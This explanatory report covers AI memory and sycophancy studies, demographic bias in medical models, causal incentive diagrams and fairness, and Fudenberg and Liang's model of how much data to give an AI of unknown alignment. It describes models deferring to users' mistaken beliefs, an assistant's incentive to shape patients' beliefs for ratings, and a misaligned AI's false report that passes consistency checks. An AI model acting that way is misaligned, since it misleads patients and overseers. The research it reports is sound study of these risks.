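According to the students, GPT-4.1 Mini described their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The students had not necessarily discussed politics. One had asked about statistics, lab results and professional emails. One model declined to guess this student's views, but the other inferred moderate views, partly from the student's concern for accurate data.

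### Short notes or the full record

An assistant with a memory usually works from short notes about old conversations rather than the full text. A separate system extracts the notes, stores them and adds some of them to later prompts. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes have the same effect as full conversations.

They started with 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morals. For each question, one language model played a user with a mistaken belief, and another played an assistant that politely corrected it over several exchanges without changing the user's mind. The model under test then answered the question in one of three ways: with no context, after the full conversation, or after notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The researchers took the questions that the model had answered correctly with no context, and counted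 how often it switched to the wrong answer that the user's belief supported. These are the rates for the moral questions:

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
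| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On science and medicine, the models switched in 1.5% to 5.7% of cases after the full conversation and in 2.8% to 14.4% after notes. Results were worse with notes in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and memory system.

The full conversation contained the same moral views but changed far fewer answers, which suggests that a model that adopts a user's views isn't simply respecting the user's values.

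The notes did more harm because they left out the assistant's side of the conversation. In one case, a user argued that going to a work seminar with a cold shows dedication, and the assistant replied that going could spread the illness. Mem0 stored the user's opinion and reasons but not the reply, and the model switched to the wrong answer. Given a summary of both sides instead, the model kept the right answer.

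Other results support this explanation. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 switched 43.7% of the time if the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% if it had disagreed, so the assistant's objections had almost no effect. The rate fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake, because Mem0 does record what users say. Suppose a patient tells the clinic's assistant that she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets once she feels well, and the assistant explains why she should not. If she doesn't reply, the memory might contain her mistake but not the assistant's correction.

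The researchers also varied the text and the prompt separately. The table shows how often models changed their answers to the moral questions when the prompt presented the text as stored memories, and when the prompt added almost nothing to the text.

| Text supplied | Prompt for memories | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Full conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

Replacing the full conversation with notes added 10 to 15 percentage points, and presenting the text as memories added 4 to 9. The wording around data can therefore affect the answers even when the content is identical, though here it had a smaller effect than the content.

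With summaries of both sides of the conversation instead of Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2's rate on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, although the summaries were about as short as the notes. The summaries also did slightly better on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations, with 75.7% correct against 73.6%. But the method cannot update an old summary, so contradictions would probably accumulate over months of use.

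### Memories that affect unrelated answers

A memory about one subject can also affect an answer about another. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this, for sycophancy, and for the ability to use relevant memories. Each model received 4 to 16 short statements about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, an irrelevant statement could affect the answer, as when a memory about someone's education shapes a reply about health. In another 200, the user held a belief that should not have affected an objective answer.

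The median model failed 53% of the tests for irrelevant memories and about 98% of those for sycophancy. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that produced failures, so these rates don't estimate how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. They also gave each model three attempts at each test and counted the test as failed if any answer was bad. A model that gave a bad answer 40% of the time, independently on each attempt, would fail 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the tests.

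GPT-5.2 failed only 4% of the tests of whether a model ignores irrelevant memories, while one version of Qwen3 failed 91%. Models that were good at using relevant memories were not reliably good at ignoring irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the tests that required a memory, but it failed all of the sycophancy tests.

### The same emergency with a different label

A record may also contain labels such as a patient's race or income. *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, Nature Medicine, April 2025) tested how these labels affect medical advice. Omar's team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical details, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency,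 tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and one of the 32 versions of each case was a control with no label, according to TechTarget.

The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the control, and more often than doctors did. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that for some LGBTQIA+ labels, models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than the clinical facts justified. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or no tests for those labelled as low- or middle-income.

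The labels therefore led to more intervention for some disadvantaged groups and less testing for others. Unnecessary procedures and missed scans can both harm patients. These two errors might partly cancel out in an audit that measured only the total amount of care.

UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in only 67% of cases. Removing the labels might not completely hide the information they carry, just as redacting the applications did not completely hide gender.

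### When withholding information does harm

Personal information can also make an answer safer. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant what to take for a sore knee. If the assistant can't see that she has kidney disease, it may suggest ibuprofen, which could damage her kidneys further.

Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using a stored memory. They then tested a filter that gave the model only memories similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But the filter achieved this mostly by withholding memories, including useful ones, and failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

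Having another language model choose the memories was less drastic. Failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 19% to 27%. But sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to questions about that subject. A filter can remove a memory about someone's degree when the question is medical, but it would be less likely to remove their mistaken belief about medicine. Telling the model how to use such memories may work better. One of the better prompts in the study instructed models to distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

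Bensal and colleagues found that knowing the user's view helped GPT-5.2 when the user was right. On questions the model had answered wrongly with no context, a conversation or notes containing the user's correct view led it to the right answer 38% to 43% of the time in science and medicine, and 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions. The moral result comes from only about ten questions, because the model had answered nearly all the moral questions correctly without context. It also shows the same deference to the user as before, which does harm when the user is wrong.

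Race or ancestry can be medically relevant. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a patient's African descent when it diagnosed a type of kidney damage. The diagnosis and reasoning were clinically appropriate, but the automated test for bias lowered the answer's score because it mentioned ancestry. A test that requires identical answers for every group would penalise some good medical answers.

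A model that infers someone's circumstances from a label is harder to judge. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* tested models that read patients' messages and identify what might stop them from taking HIV medication. Adding the patient's race and gender changed the predicted barrier 19% of the time for the researchers' own model and 18% for GPT-4.1. In their model, 65% of these changes were to the patient's social situation, a category closely linked to stigma. The researchers argue that this may be appropriate, because people in different groups can face different barriers. But a model that relied on stereotypes could produce the same result, so the researchers would need to find out whether those patients really did face stigma.

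### From 2025 models to those of late 2026

The exact rates probably do not carry over to newer models, because they already differ greatly between models of the same period. Unlike most of the other models that Jain and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when given students' conversations or profiles. Its successor, GPT-5.2, had the lowest failure rates in PersistBench for both irrelevant memories and sycophancy, but still failed 59% of the sycophancy tests. Good results with one form of memory also do not guarantee good results with another, since Mem0's notes changed 41% of GPT-5.2's correct moral answers.

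The effects of demographic labels have not steadily disappeared in newer models either. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the group's earlier test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. Some extra screening might be defensible if a group has a higher risk, but a model that recommends it for everyone with a label is not using the other facts of the case.

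*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same test to OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that bases its answers on published research. The assistant's decisions on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across sociodemographic labels, but its recommendations for mental health screening differed sharply. Published guidance may improve consistency most where it sets clear rules.

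*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on dental X-rays. All three responded to demographic labels, but in different ways. For example, Claude predicted worse outcomes for Black patients, while race had no effect on GPT-5.4's outcome predictions. A clinic that switched models could therefore remove one bias and introduce another.

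GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in these studies, so the studies provide no direct evidence about GPT-6 and its successors. The memory systems are changing too. Bensal and colleagues tested the default settings of paid services in March 2026, and a vendor can change how its software writes notes even if the clinic keeps the same model.

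## Can a designer predict which data an agent will use, and what for?

A clinic can run an ablation test only on a working system, which it may already have paid for by then. Causal influence diagrams let a designer ask similar questions earlier, using only a sketch of what affects what. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make difficult decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict how a system will behave if training makes it very good at earning its reward. Researchers still use these diagrams, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which studies whether people can get a model to report what it knows.

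Each variable in the diagram is a node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the system's choices, and utility nodes for whatever training pushes the system to increase. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the system sees the variable the arrow comes from before it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop.

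### A sore throat in ten variables

Suppose a patient with a sore throat writes to the clinic's AI assistant, which can promise antibiotics or explain that she doesn't need them. A week later she gives a star rating, which is the assistant's reward. Antibiotics help if her infection is bacterial but not if it is viral.

The assistant sees the reading from a throat swab, a red or green flag that the records software computes from it, and the patient's old messages. Some of the clinic's test kits are old and tend to read high, and the assistant doesn't know which kit the nurse used. It also doesn't know how much schooling the patient had, which affects how she writes and how readily she believes what the assistant tells her.

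| Variable | What directly affects it | Kind of node |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | – | Chance |
| Test kit | – | Chance |
| Swab reading | Illness, test kit | Chance |
| Colour flag | Swab reading | Chance |
| Schooling | – | Chance |
| Old messages | Schooling | Chance |
| Reply | Swab reading, colour flag, old messages | Decision |
| Recovery | Illness, reply | Chance |
| Belief about antibiotics | Schooling, reply | Chance |
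| Star rating | Recovery, belief | Utility |

Two variables can carry information about each other if a path of arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether they do depends on what the assistant already knows:

- Illness → swab reading → colour flag is a chain. The flag is a clue to the illness, but it adds nothing once the assistant knows the reading, because the software had nothing else to go on.
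- Old messages ← schooling → belief is a fork. The messages are a clue to what the patient will believe, because her schooling affects both. They would add nothing if the assistant knew her schooling.
- Illness → swab reading ← test kit is a collider, where two arrows meet. The kit alone reveals nothing about the illness. But once the assistant knows that the reading is high, it matters whether the kit was one of those that read high anyway.

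Knowing a variable therefore blocks a chain or a fork, but opens a collider. Knowing something that the collider affects, such as the flag, also opens the collider. If what the assistant knows blocks every path between two variables, they are d-separated, and learning one reveals nothing more about the other.

### Three tests

To test whether seeing a variable could be useful, a designer adds an arrow from it to the decision in the diagram. The variable has no value of information if it is d-separated from the reward, given the decision and everything else the system sees. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it is not d-separated, seeing it would improve the best achievable reward for at least some of the probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. The test excludes variables the decision affects, such as recovery, because the assistant can't see them before replying.

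The colour flag fails this test because the swab reading blocks its path to the illness. The test kit passes because the reading is a collider. Schooling passes because it affects belief, which in turn affects the rating.

If a hidden variable would be useful, the system may try to infer it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that recommends how much a person should eat. The software can't measure physical activity, so it relies on a step count. The clinic's assistant could likewise estimate schooling from old messages.

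The response test identifies variables that the best decision may have to depend on. The designer first removes the arrows into the decision from inputs that have no value (here, the flag). If a path of arrows still runs from a variable to the decision, there may be a response incentive, meaning that every best policy would change some decisions if that variable changed. A path runs from schooling through old messages to the reply, so the best reply may depend on a patient's schooling even though nobody gave the assistant that information.

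There may be a control incentive if arrows lead from the decision to a variable and on to the reward. To define it, write *U* for the reward, *X* for the variable and *d* for an alternative decision. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, some *d* gives

E[*U* with *X* as *d* would have left it] ≠ E[*U*]

Suppose a patient with a viral cold gives an AI assistant five stars for promising her antibiotics. If the assistant had explained that antibiotics don't cure colds, she would have believed it. If she would give the same promise only two stars while holding that belief, then part of the reward depends on what she believes, and the assistant gains by influencing it. "Incentive" here describes which policies score best, and doesn't imply that the assistant wants anything.

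| Variable | Could seeing it help? | Could the best reply have to respond to it? | Could the assistant gain by controlling it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test kit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swab reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour flag | No | No | No |
| Schooling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Old messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovery | Too late to see | No | Yes |
| Belief about antibiotics | Too late to see | No | Yes |

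The assistant would presumably earn better ratings if its patients had milder illnesses to begin with, but its replies cannot change that. Carey, Langlois and colleagues introduced the control test in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), partly to exclude such cases. Under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

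### Changing what the agent gains by controlling

A designer can remove a control incentive by cutting the causal path either from the agent's decision to the variable or from the variable to the reward. Everitt and colleagues consider software that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The software could earn more reward by changing users' opinions, for example if posts that stir up strong emotions make users' clicks easier to predict. The researchers propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. A designer could similarly reward the assistant according to the rating that a model predicts from what the patient believed before the reply.

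The agent would then no longer gain by changing her beliefs, but it would still gain by agreeing with them. Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another.

If investors trust a system that predicts bankruptcies, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may cause the bankruptcy and so prove correct. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a proposal that stops the system from earning a reward this way by tossing a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system gets no reward for accuracy. On tails, the system gets the reward but nobody reads the answer.

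*MONA* (2025) uses the control test to compare training methods for agents that act in several steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper's alternative trains each step only on its immediate reward and on approval that takes the future into account, which leaves the agent with a control incentive on the current step alone. The agent would therefore gain nothing by using one step to prepare to tamper with a later reward.

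### What the diagram leaves out

Recovery and belief get the same results in the table, although the clinic wants the assistant to influence only recovery. A "yes" means only that the diagram allows the effect. The tests don't measure the size of an incentive, so they can't show whether the assistant would earn most of its stars by curing people or by misleading them.

A "no" is firmer, but it depends on the diagram being right. For example, if the old test kits are all at the clinic's poorest branch, the kit is also related to schooling, and the diagram is missing an arrow. Some arrows are easy to get right because the designer chose the inputs and the reward. For the rest, the designer can repeat the tests on several plausible versions of the diagram.

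The tests also describe the best possible policy, which real training may not find. An assistant trained on a few hundred conversations might follow the flag by accident, or ignore the swab. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but argue that the assumption indicates what a system will tend towards as it becomes more capable. A designer can therefore use the tests to decide what to look for, but still needs an ablation test to find out what a particular system does.

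### What happens after blinding?

Blinding means withholding a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, from a system's inputs. The response test shows why this may achieve little. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Here, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects her grades through the quality of her education, while gender has no effect on her school, education or grades.

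The best predictor ignores gender, even though gender is one of its inputs. It does respond to race, which is not an input, because changing an applicant's race could change her school and therefore her prediction. Everitt and colleagues call this counterfactual unfairness. Testing whether the model would benefit from seeing race would not reveal the problem. Race has no value of information here, because the school already contains everything about race that helps to predict grades.

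The university could prevent it by withholding the school as well. But race would then have value of information, so if another input were correlated with race, the model would use it.

Some people would not call a prediction unfair just because race affects it through a relevant fact. In the 1970s, Berkeley admitted a higher proportion of male applicants than female applicants, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to fill each department with the right number of students. The other secretly wants fewer women and uses department choice to guess applicants' gender. Gender affects admission through department choice at both universities, but only the second has a reason to infer it. An outsider may not know a university's real aim, but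 a model's developer knows what it trained the model to do.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to causal definitions of fairness. They doubt that anyone can say precisely what it would mean to change a person's race and nothing else about them. They also point out that one prominent definition is so strict that, in many situations, it permits only algorithms that make the same decision for everyone.

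### How a fair target can produce unfair predictions

A model can treat groups unequally even when its training target does not. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022), the researchers call this introduced unfairness. One measure of it compares the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average outcomes. Write *Y* for the outcome, *Ŷ* for the prediction, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ for the groups:

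introduced gap = |E[*Ŷ* | *a*₁] − E[*Ŷ* | *a*₀]| − |E[*Y* | *a*₁] − E[*Y* | *a*₀]|

If this is positive, the model has added to the difference between the groups.

In one of their examples, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an initial test. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. The final test is fair. In both sexes, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of the others pass it, so half of each sex pass. The initial test is biased, because all the men with high aptitude pass it but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. In both sexes, 5% of people with low aptitude pass the initial test.

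If the model isn't given a person's sex, its best prediction is that anyone who passed the initial test has a 90.5% chance of passing the final one, and anyone who failed has a 9.5% chance. A higher share of men than women passed the initial test (52.5% against 47.5%), so the average prediction is 52.0% for men and 48.0% for women, a gap of about four percentage points that the model has introduced.

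Gender, like the test kit in the clinic, has value of information because it helps to interpret a biased reading. The table shows the best predictions, calculated from the example's numbers, when the model is also given a person's gender.

| Initial test | Without sex as an input | Men, with sex as an input | Women, with sex as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90.5% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| Failed | 9.5% | 5.0% | 13.6% |
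| Average for women | 48.0% | – | 50.0% |
| Average for men | 52.0% | 50.0% | – |

Adding sex removes the gap, mainly because a woman who failed the initial test is more likely to have high aptitude than a man who failed it. This works for any target if the training method rewards a model for predicting the average outcome, as squared error does. If *X* stands for the other inputs and the model also sees the group *a*, its best prediction is E[*Y* | *X*, *a*]. Averaging over everyone in the group gives

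E[*Ŷ* | *a*] = E[*Y* | *a*]

so the model can't add to the difference between groups. But this is only a statement about averages. Women who passed the initial test now get a slightly lower prediction than before, and they might reasonably object.

It also fails if the school turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone who passed the initial test is accepted whether or not the model knows their sex, so men still do better by five percentage points. Ashurst and colleagues give a more extreme case. In their example, 80% of male job applicants have maths degrees and 80% of female applicants have statistics degrees, and 51% of the mathematicians and 49% of the statisticians pass a hiring test. A model that has to predict "pass" or "fail" is right most often if it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. This widens the gap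 between men and women from 1.2 percentage points to 60. A clinic also turns predictions into yes-or-no decisions when it uses risk scores to choose which patients to call.

To see how common introduced gaps might be, the researchers generated 1,000 random models that met their conditions for each type of prediction. The gap grew by more than one percentage point in 20% of the models with yes-or-no predictions and in 16% of those that predicted averages. Random models may not resemble real data, but the result suggests that meeting the conditions often produces no noticeable gap.

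### Diabetes screening with and without race

Medicine provides a practical case for including race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained models to estimate diabetes risk for about 18,000 American adults in a national health survey. Earlier research suggested screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. One model used age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Another also used race and ethnicity.

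The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. For example, it estimated the risk of a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 at 1.15%, below the cut-off, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. It estimated the risk of a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 at 1.9%, but the true figure for such patients was 1.3%.

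Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have had one that was not worth its costs. Leaving out race therefore made decisions worse for both groups. Similarly, tools that predict reoffending without data on sex tend to overestimate women's risk, which could keep some women in jail unnecessarily.

Adding race did not correct the errors caused by a biased training target, however. Everyone in the survey had a blood test, which also detected diabetes that doctors had never diagnosed. When the researchers trained a model only on doctors' diagnoses, it underestimated the risk in every group, even though race was an input. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may have had less access to a doctor.

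This follows from the equation for group averages, under which a model's average prediction for each group matches the average of the training target, including any bias in that target. Suppose that 2% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and that doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in one group but only 60% in the other. A model that knows each person's group will predict average risks of 1.8% and 1.2%. If everyone in a group gets the same score, only the first group passes the 1.5% cut-off. With such a target, adding race or any other input can help or harm, depending on how that input relates to both diagnosis and disease.

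Even with a good target, the benefit of including race may be small. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) describes a study of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer led by Madison Coots, who also co-wrote the diabetes paper. Predictions without race were again wrong for particular groups. AJMC (2024) reports that they were too low for Black people and too high for Asian and Hispanic people, so the direction of the error differs from one disease to another. But most people would have received the same decision either way (95% or more, according to the Drugs.com version of the HealthDay report). Most of those whose decisions changed would have been close to the cut-off, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening nearly balance.

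### Race in clinical formulas

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using formulas that include race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

The best-known example is the formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Older versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which made kidney disease look milder. According to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), this delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. A 2021 version omits race, but McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

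In heart disease, race had the opposite effect. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a calculator that estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors, which may have led doctors to overprescribe cholesterol-lowering statins to them. A newer set of equations, PREVENT, leaves race out. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor says that using PREVENT went from the exception to the norm in March 2026.

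People can defend race-free formulas and still accept that race can improve a prediction. Some worry that including race encourages people to see racial groups as biologically different, a harm that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept could outweigh the benefits. Others think race is a poor substitute for whatever actually affects the risk. A research team covered by TechTarget recommends avoiding race in prediction models, or explaining what it stands for and why.

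A causal diagram helps make that recommendation precise. If race is related to a disease only through diet, income or exposure to pollution, measuring those things would block the path, and race would not improve the prediction any further. A blood test for diabetes removes most of the need for race, because it measures the disease itself. Where nobody can afford such measurements for every patient, designers must still choose between a less accurate score and one that uses race.

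Removing race from a formula also takes coordination. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) says that harmful tools can persist because clinicians, software vendors, medical societies and insurers share responsibility for them. It warns that AI could spread existing biases further. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that removing race from clinical AI isn't enough, because historically biased data continue to influence it.

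## How much should an AI of unknown alignment be shown?

Causal diagrams help a designer who knows the system's reward. A clinic that buys a finished assistant may not know the reward, but it still has to decide which data the assistant may see. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model this decision mathematically in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, the AI is either aligned, meaning it pursues the designer's objective, or misaligned, and the designer can't tell which.

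The first version of the model, from September 2025, shows most clearly how a false report can go unnoticed. A designer must decide which patients to treat. A correct treatment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and no treatment earns 0, so treating a group is worthwhile if at least half its members need it. The designer knows from past records how often the treatment works in each broad group, such as an age band, but not how further attributes, such as scans or doctors' notes, relate to a patient's need for treatment.

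The designer chooses which of those attributes the AI may see. The AI then reports what share of patients with each value of the attribute need treatment, and the designer treats the groups whose reported share is at least 50%. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI sends the most harmful report that is consistent with what the designer already knows.

### A false report that adds up

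Suppose that 40% of the clinic's patients need a treatment. If the clinic shows the AI nothing, the AI can treat everyone and score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points per patient, or treat no one and score 0, so it treats no one.

Now suppose it shows the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups A and B. In truth, everyone in A needs treatment and nobody in B does.

| Group | Share of patients | True rate of need | False report |
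|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 40% |

If the AI tells the truth, the clinic treats group A and earns 0.4. If it sends the false report, the clinic treats group B and earns −0.6. This is the worst possible result, because at most 60% of patients can be treated wrongly.

The clinic can check the group sizes and the overall rate of need, but the false report passes both checks because two thirds of 60% is 40%. To catch the error, the clinic would have to know how need differs between A and B, which is what it wanted the AI to find out.

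### Why rare attributes limit the damage

The overall rate does rule out some false reports. To get a group treated, the AI must report that at least half of its members need treatment. If the group contains a share *s* of all patients, the members reported as needing treatment make up at least *s*/2 of all patients. That can't exceed the overall rate of 40%, so the AI can't get more than 80% of patients treated.

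Suppose the attribute marks only 1% of patients, and the AI sees the other 99% as a single group. It can't report that half of that group needs treatment, because that would mean 49.5% of all patients need it. It can affect only the decision about the marked 1%, so the clinic can gain or lose at most 0.01.

The same protection holds until the attribute marks 20% of patients. At that point the AI can report that half of the remaining 80% need treatment, which accounts for all of the 40% known to need it. If all the marked patients actually need treatment, only a quarter of the others do, and treating the others earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. With an attribute that marks 19%, the worst result is −0.19.

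The total share of patients that the attributes let the AI single out matters more than the number of attributes. Ten attributes that each mark a different 1% expose 10% of patients. An AI that reads a mailbox could tell almost every patient from every other, so it could assemble nearly any group of them.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

Each choice of attribute gives the clinic a best case and a worst case. The efficient frontier is the set of pairs where the clinic can't improve one case without worsening the other. When 40% of patients need treatment, the frontier is made up of two straight lines connecting three points. Let *m* be the weight the clinic puts on the worst case, which could be its estimate of the probability that the AI is misaligned.

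| Point | Patients the attribute marks | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when *m* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |

Each option's value is (1 − *m*) times its best case plus *m* times its worst. This gives 0.4 − *m* for trust and 0.2 − 0.4*m* for the hedge, which are equal when *m* is 1/3. Moving from distrust to the hedge lowers the worst case by as much as it raises the best case, but moving from the hedge to full trust lowers the worst case by twice as much as it raises the best.

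The hedge point exists only for groups whose rate of need is between one third and two thirds. If 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute marks 30% of them, the AI can't report that half of the other 70% need it. The exchange therefore stays one for one, and the clinic should either trust the AI fully or show it nothing.

On this criterion, marking only 1% of patients is never best. That choice is worth 0.01 × (1 − 2*m*), and whenever this is positive, marking more patients is worth more. An attribute that rare would suit a clinic with a fixed limit on the harm it will accept.

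### Revealing need but not harm

In the revised model of June 2026, the designer also fixes how many patients in each group receive treatment, and the AI only chooses which patients. Counting treatments is much easier than checking whether each was right. In the example above, a quota of 40% improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4, because the AI can no longer switch the treatment to the larger group. The hedge point disappears, and each extra point of possible gain now adds exactly one point of possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang warn against relying on quotas alone, because a quota reduces the AI's influence without improving the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss.

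Limiting the inputs can reduce the possible loss relative to the possible gain. Suppose the clinic can choose attributes that identify some patients who certainly need treatment, but never a group in which fewer than 25% do. It sets a quota of 20%. This is consistent with the overall rate of 40%, since 20% of patients could certainly need treatment while 25% of the other 80% do. An aligned AI picks the 20% who certainly need treatment and earns 0.2. At worst, a misaligned AI picks patients of whom only 25% need treatment and earns 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.1. The possible loss is now half the possible gain.

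The clinic should therefore show the AI information that identifies a small group with high need, without distinguishing among everyone else. It should be more careful about revealing test results that show a patient certainly doesn't need the treatment. Both kinds of information would be useful to a doctor, but the second also tells a misaligned AI which patients to mistreat. If more than half of a group needs treatment, the advice reverses, because the clinic would otherwise treat everyone, and the AI's task is to find the exceptions.

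For a rate of need *p* below one half, the best lower limit on need among patients the AI can distinguish is

1 − √((1 − *p*) / 2*m*)

once *m* is above (1 − *p*)/2. Below that, the clinic needs no limit. With *p* = 0.4, the limit is 25% when *m* is about 0.53. Without such limits, that clinic would show the AI nothing. With them, showing it something is worthwhile until *m* reaches 1/(2(1 − *p*)), or 0.83. The benefit is small, though: 0.04 points per patient when *m* is 0.53 and only 0.0004 when it is 0.8.

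Some groups are safer to hand over to the AI than others. In one example, treatment works for 44% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. The paper's formula implies that a designer who becomes more cautious should stop using the AI for the oldest group when *m* reaches 0.56, for the middle group at 0.71 and for the youngest at 0.90. The guaranteed lower limit on the share of treated patients who benefit can't exceed the group's average. It is at most 10% for the oldest patients but can reach 44% for the youngest, close to the 50% at which treatment breaks even.

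### An AI that pursues a proxy

Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is an AI that minimises the designer's payoff, though few people would expect a clinic's assistant to look for the most harmful treatment plan. They say that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, and they give training on a proxy as one cause, citing the health algorithm that predicted spending. They leave partial alignment to future work.

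A false report is still a danger when the AI pursues a proxy. An AI rewarded for the number of treatments would send the same report about groups A and B, because that report gets 60% of patients treated instead of 40%. The limits on damage also still apply, since no proxy can lead to a worse result than deliberately choosing the worst one. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) supports a cap in a different setting, where the person doesn't know how biased the AI is. A single cap on the AI's action does at least as well as any menu of limits from which the AI chooses according to its bias.

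A misaligned AI that isn't hostile may do much less harm than a hostile one, which changes the trade-off between gain and loss. Suppose the AI fills a quota *r* using a proxy unrelated to need. This amounts to picking patients at random, so the clinic's net gain is 0.4*r* − 0.6*r* = −0.2*r*, whereas a hostile AI could lower it to −*r*. If an aligned AI would produce a gain of *r*, the clinic breaks even when the probability of misalignment is 5/6, compared with 1/2 if a misaligned AI would be hostile. A clinic that prepares for hostility may therefore withhold far too much from an AI that is only pursuing the wrong goal.

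It may also withhold the wrong data. The model rates attributes by how much they reveal about need, so insurance type could look harmless even if an AI rewarded for revenue would use it to pass over sick patients.

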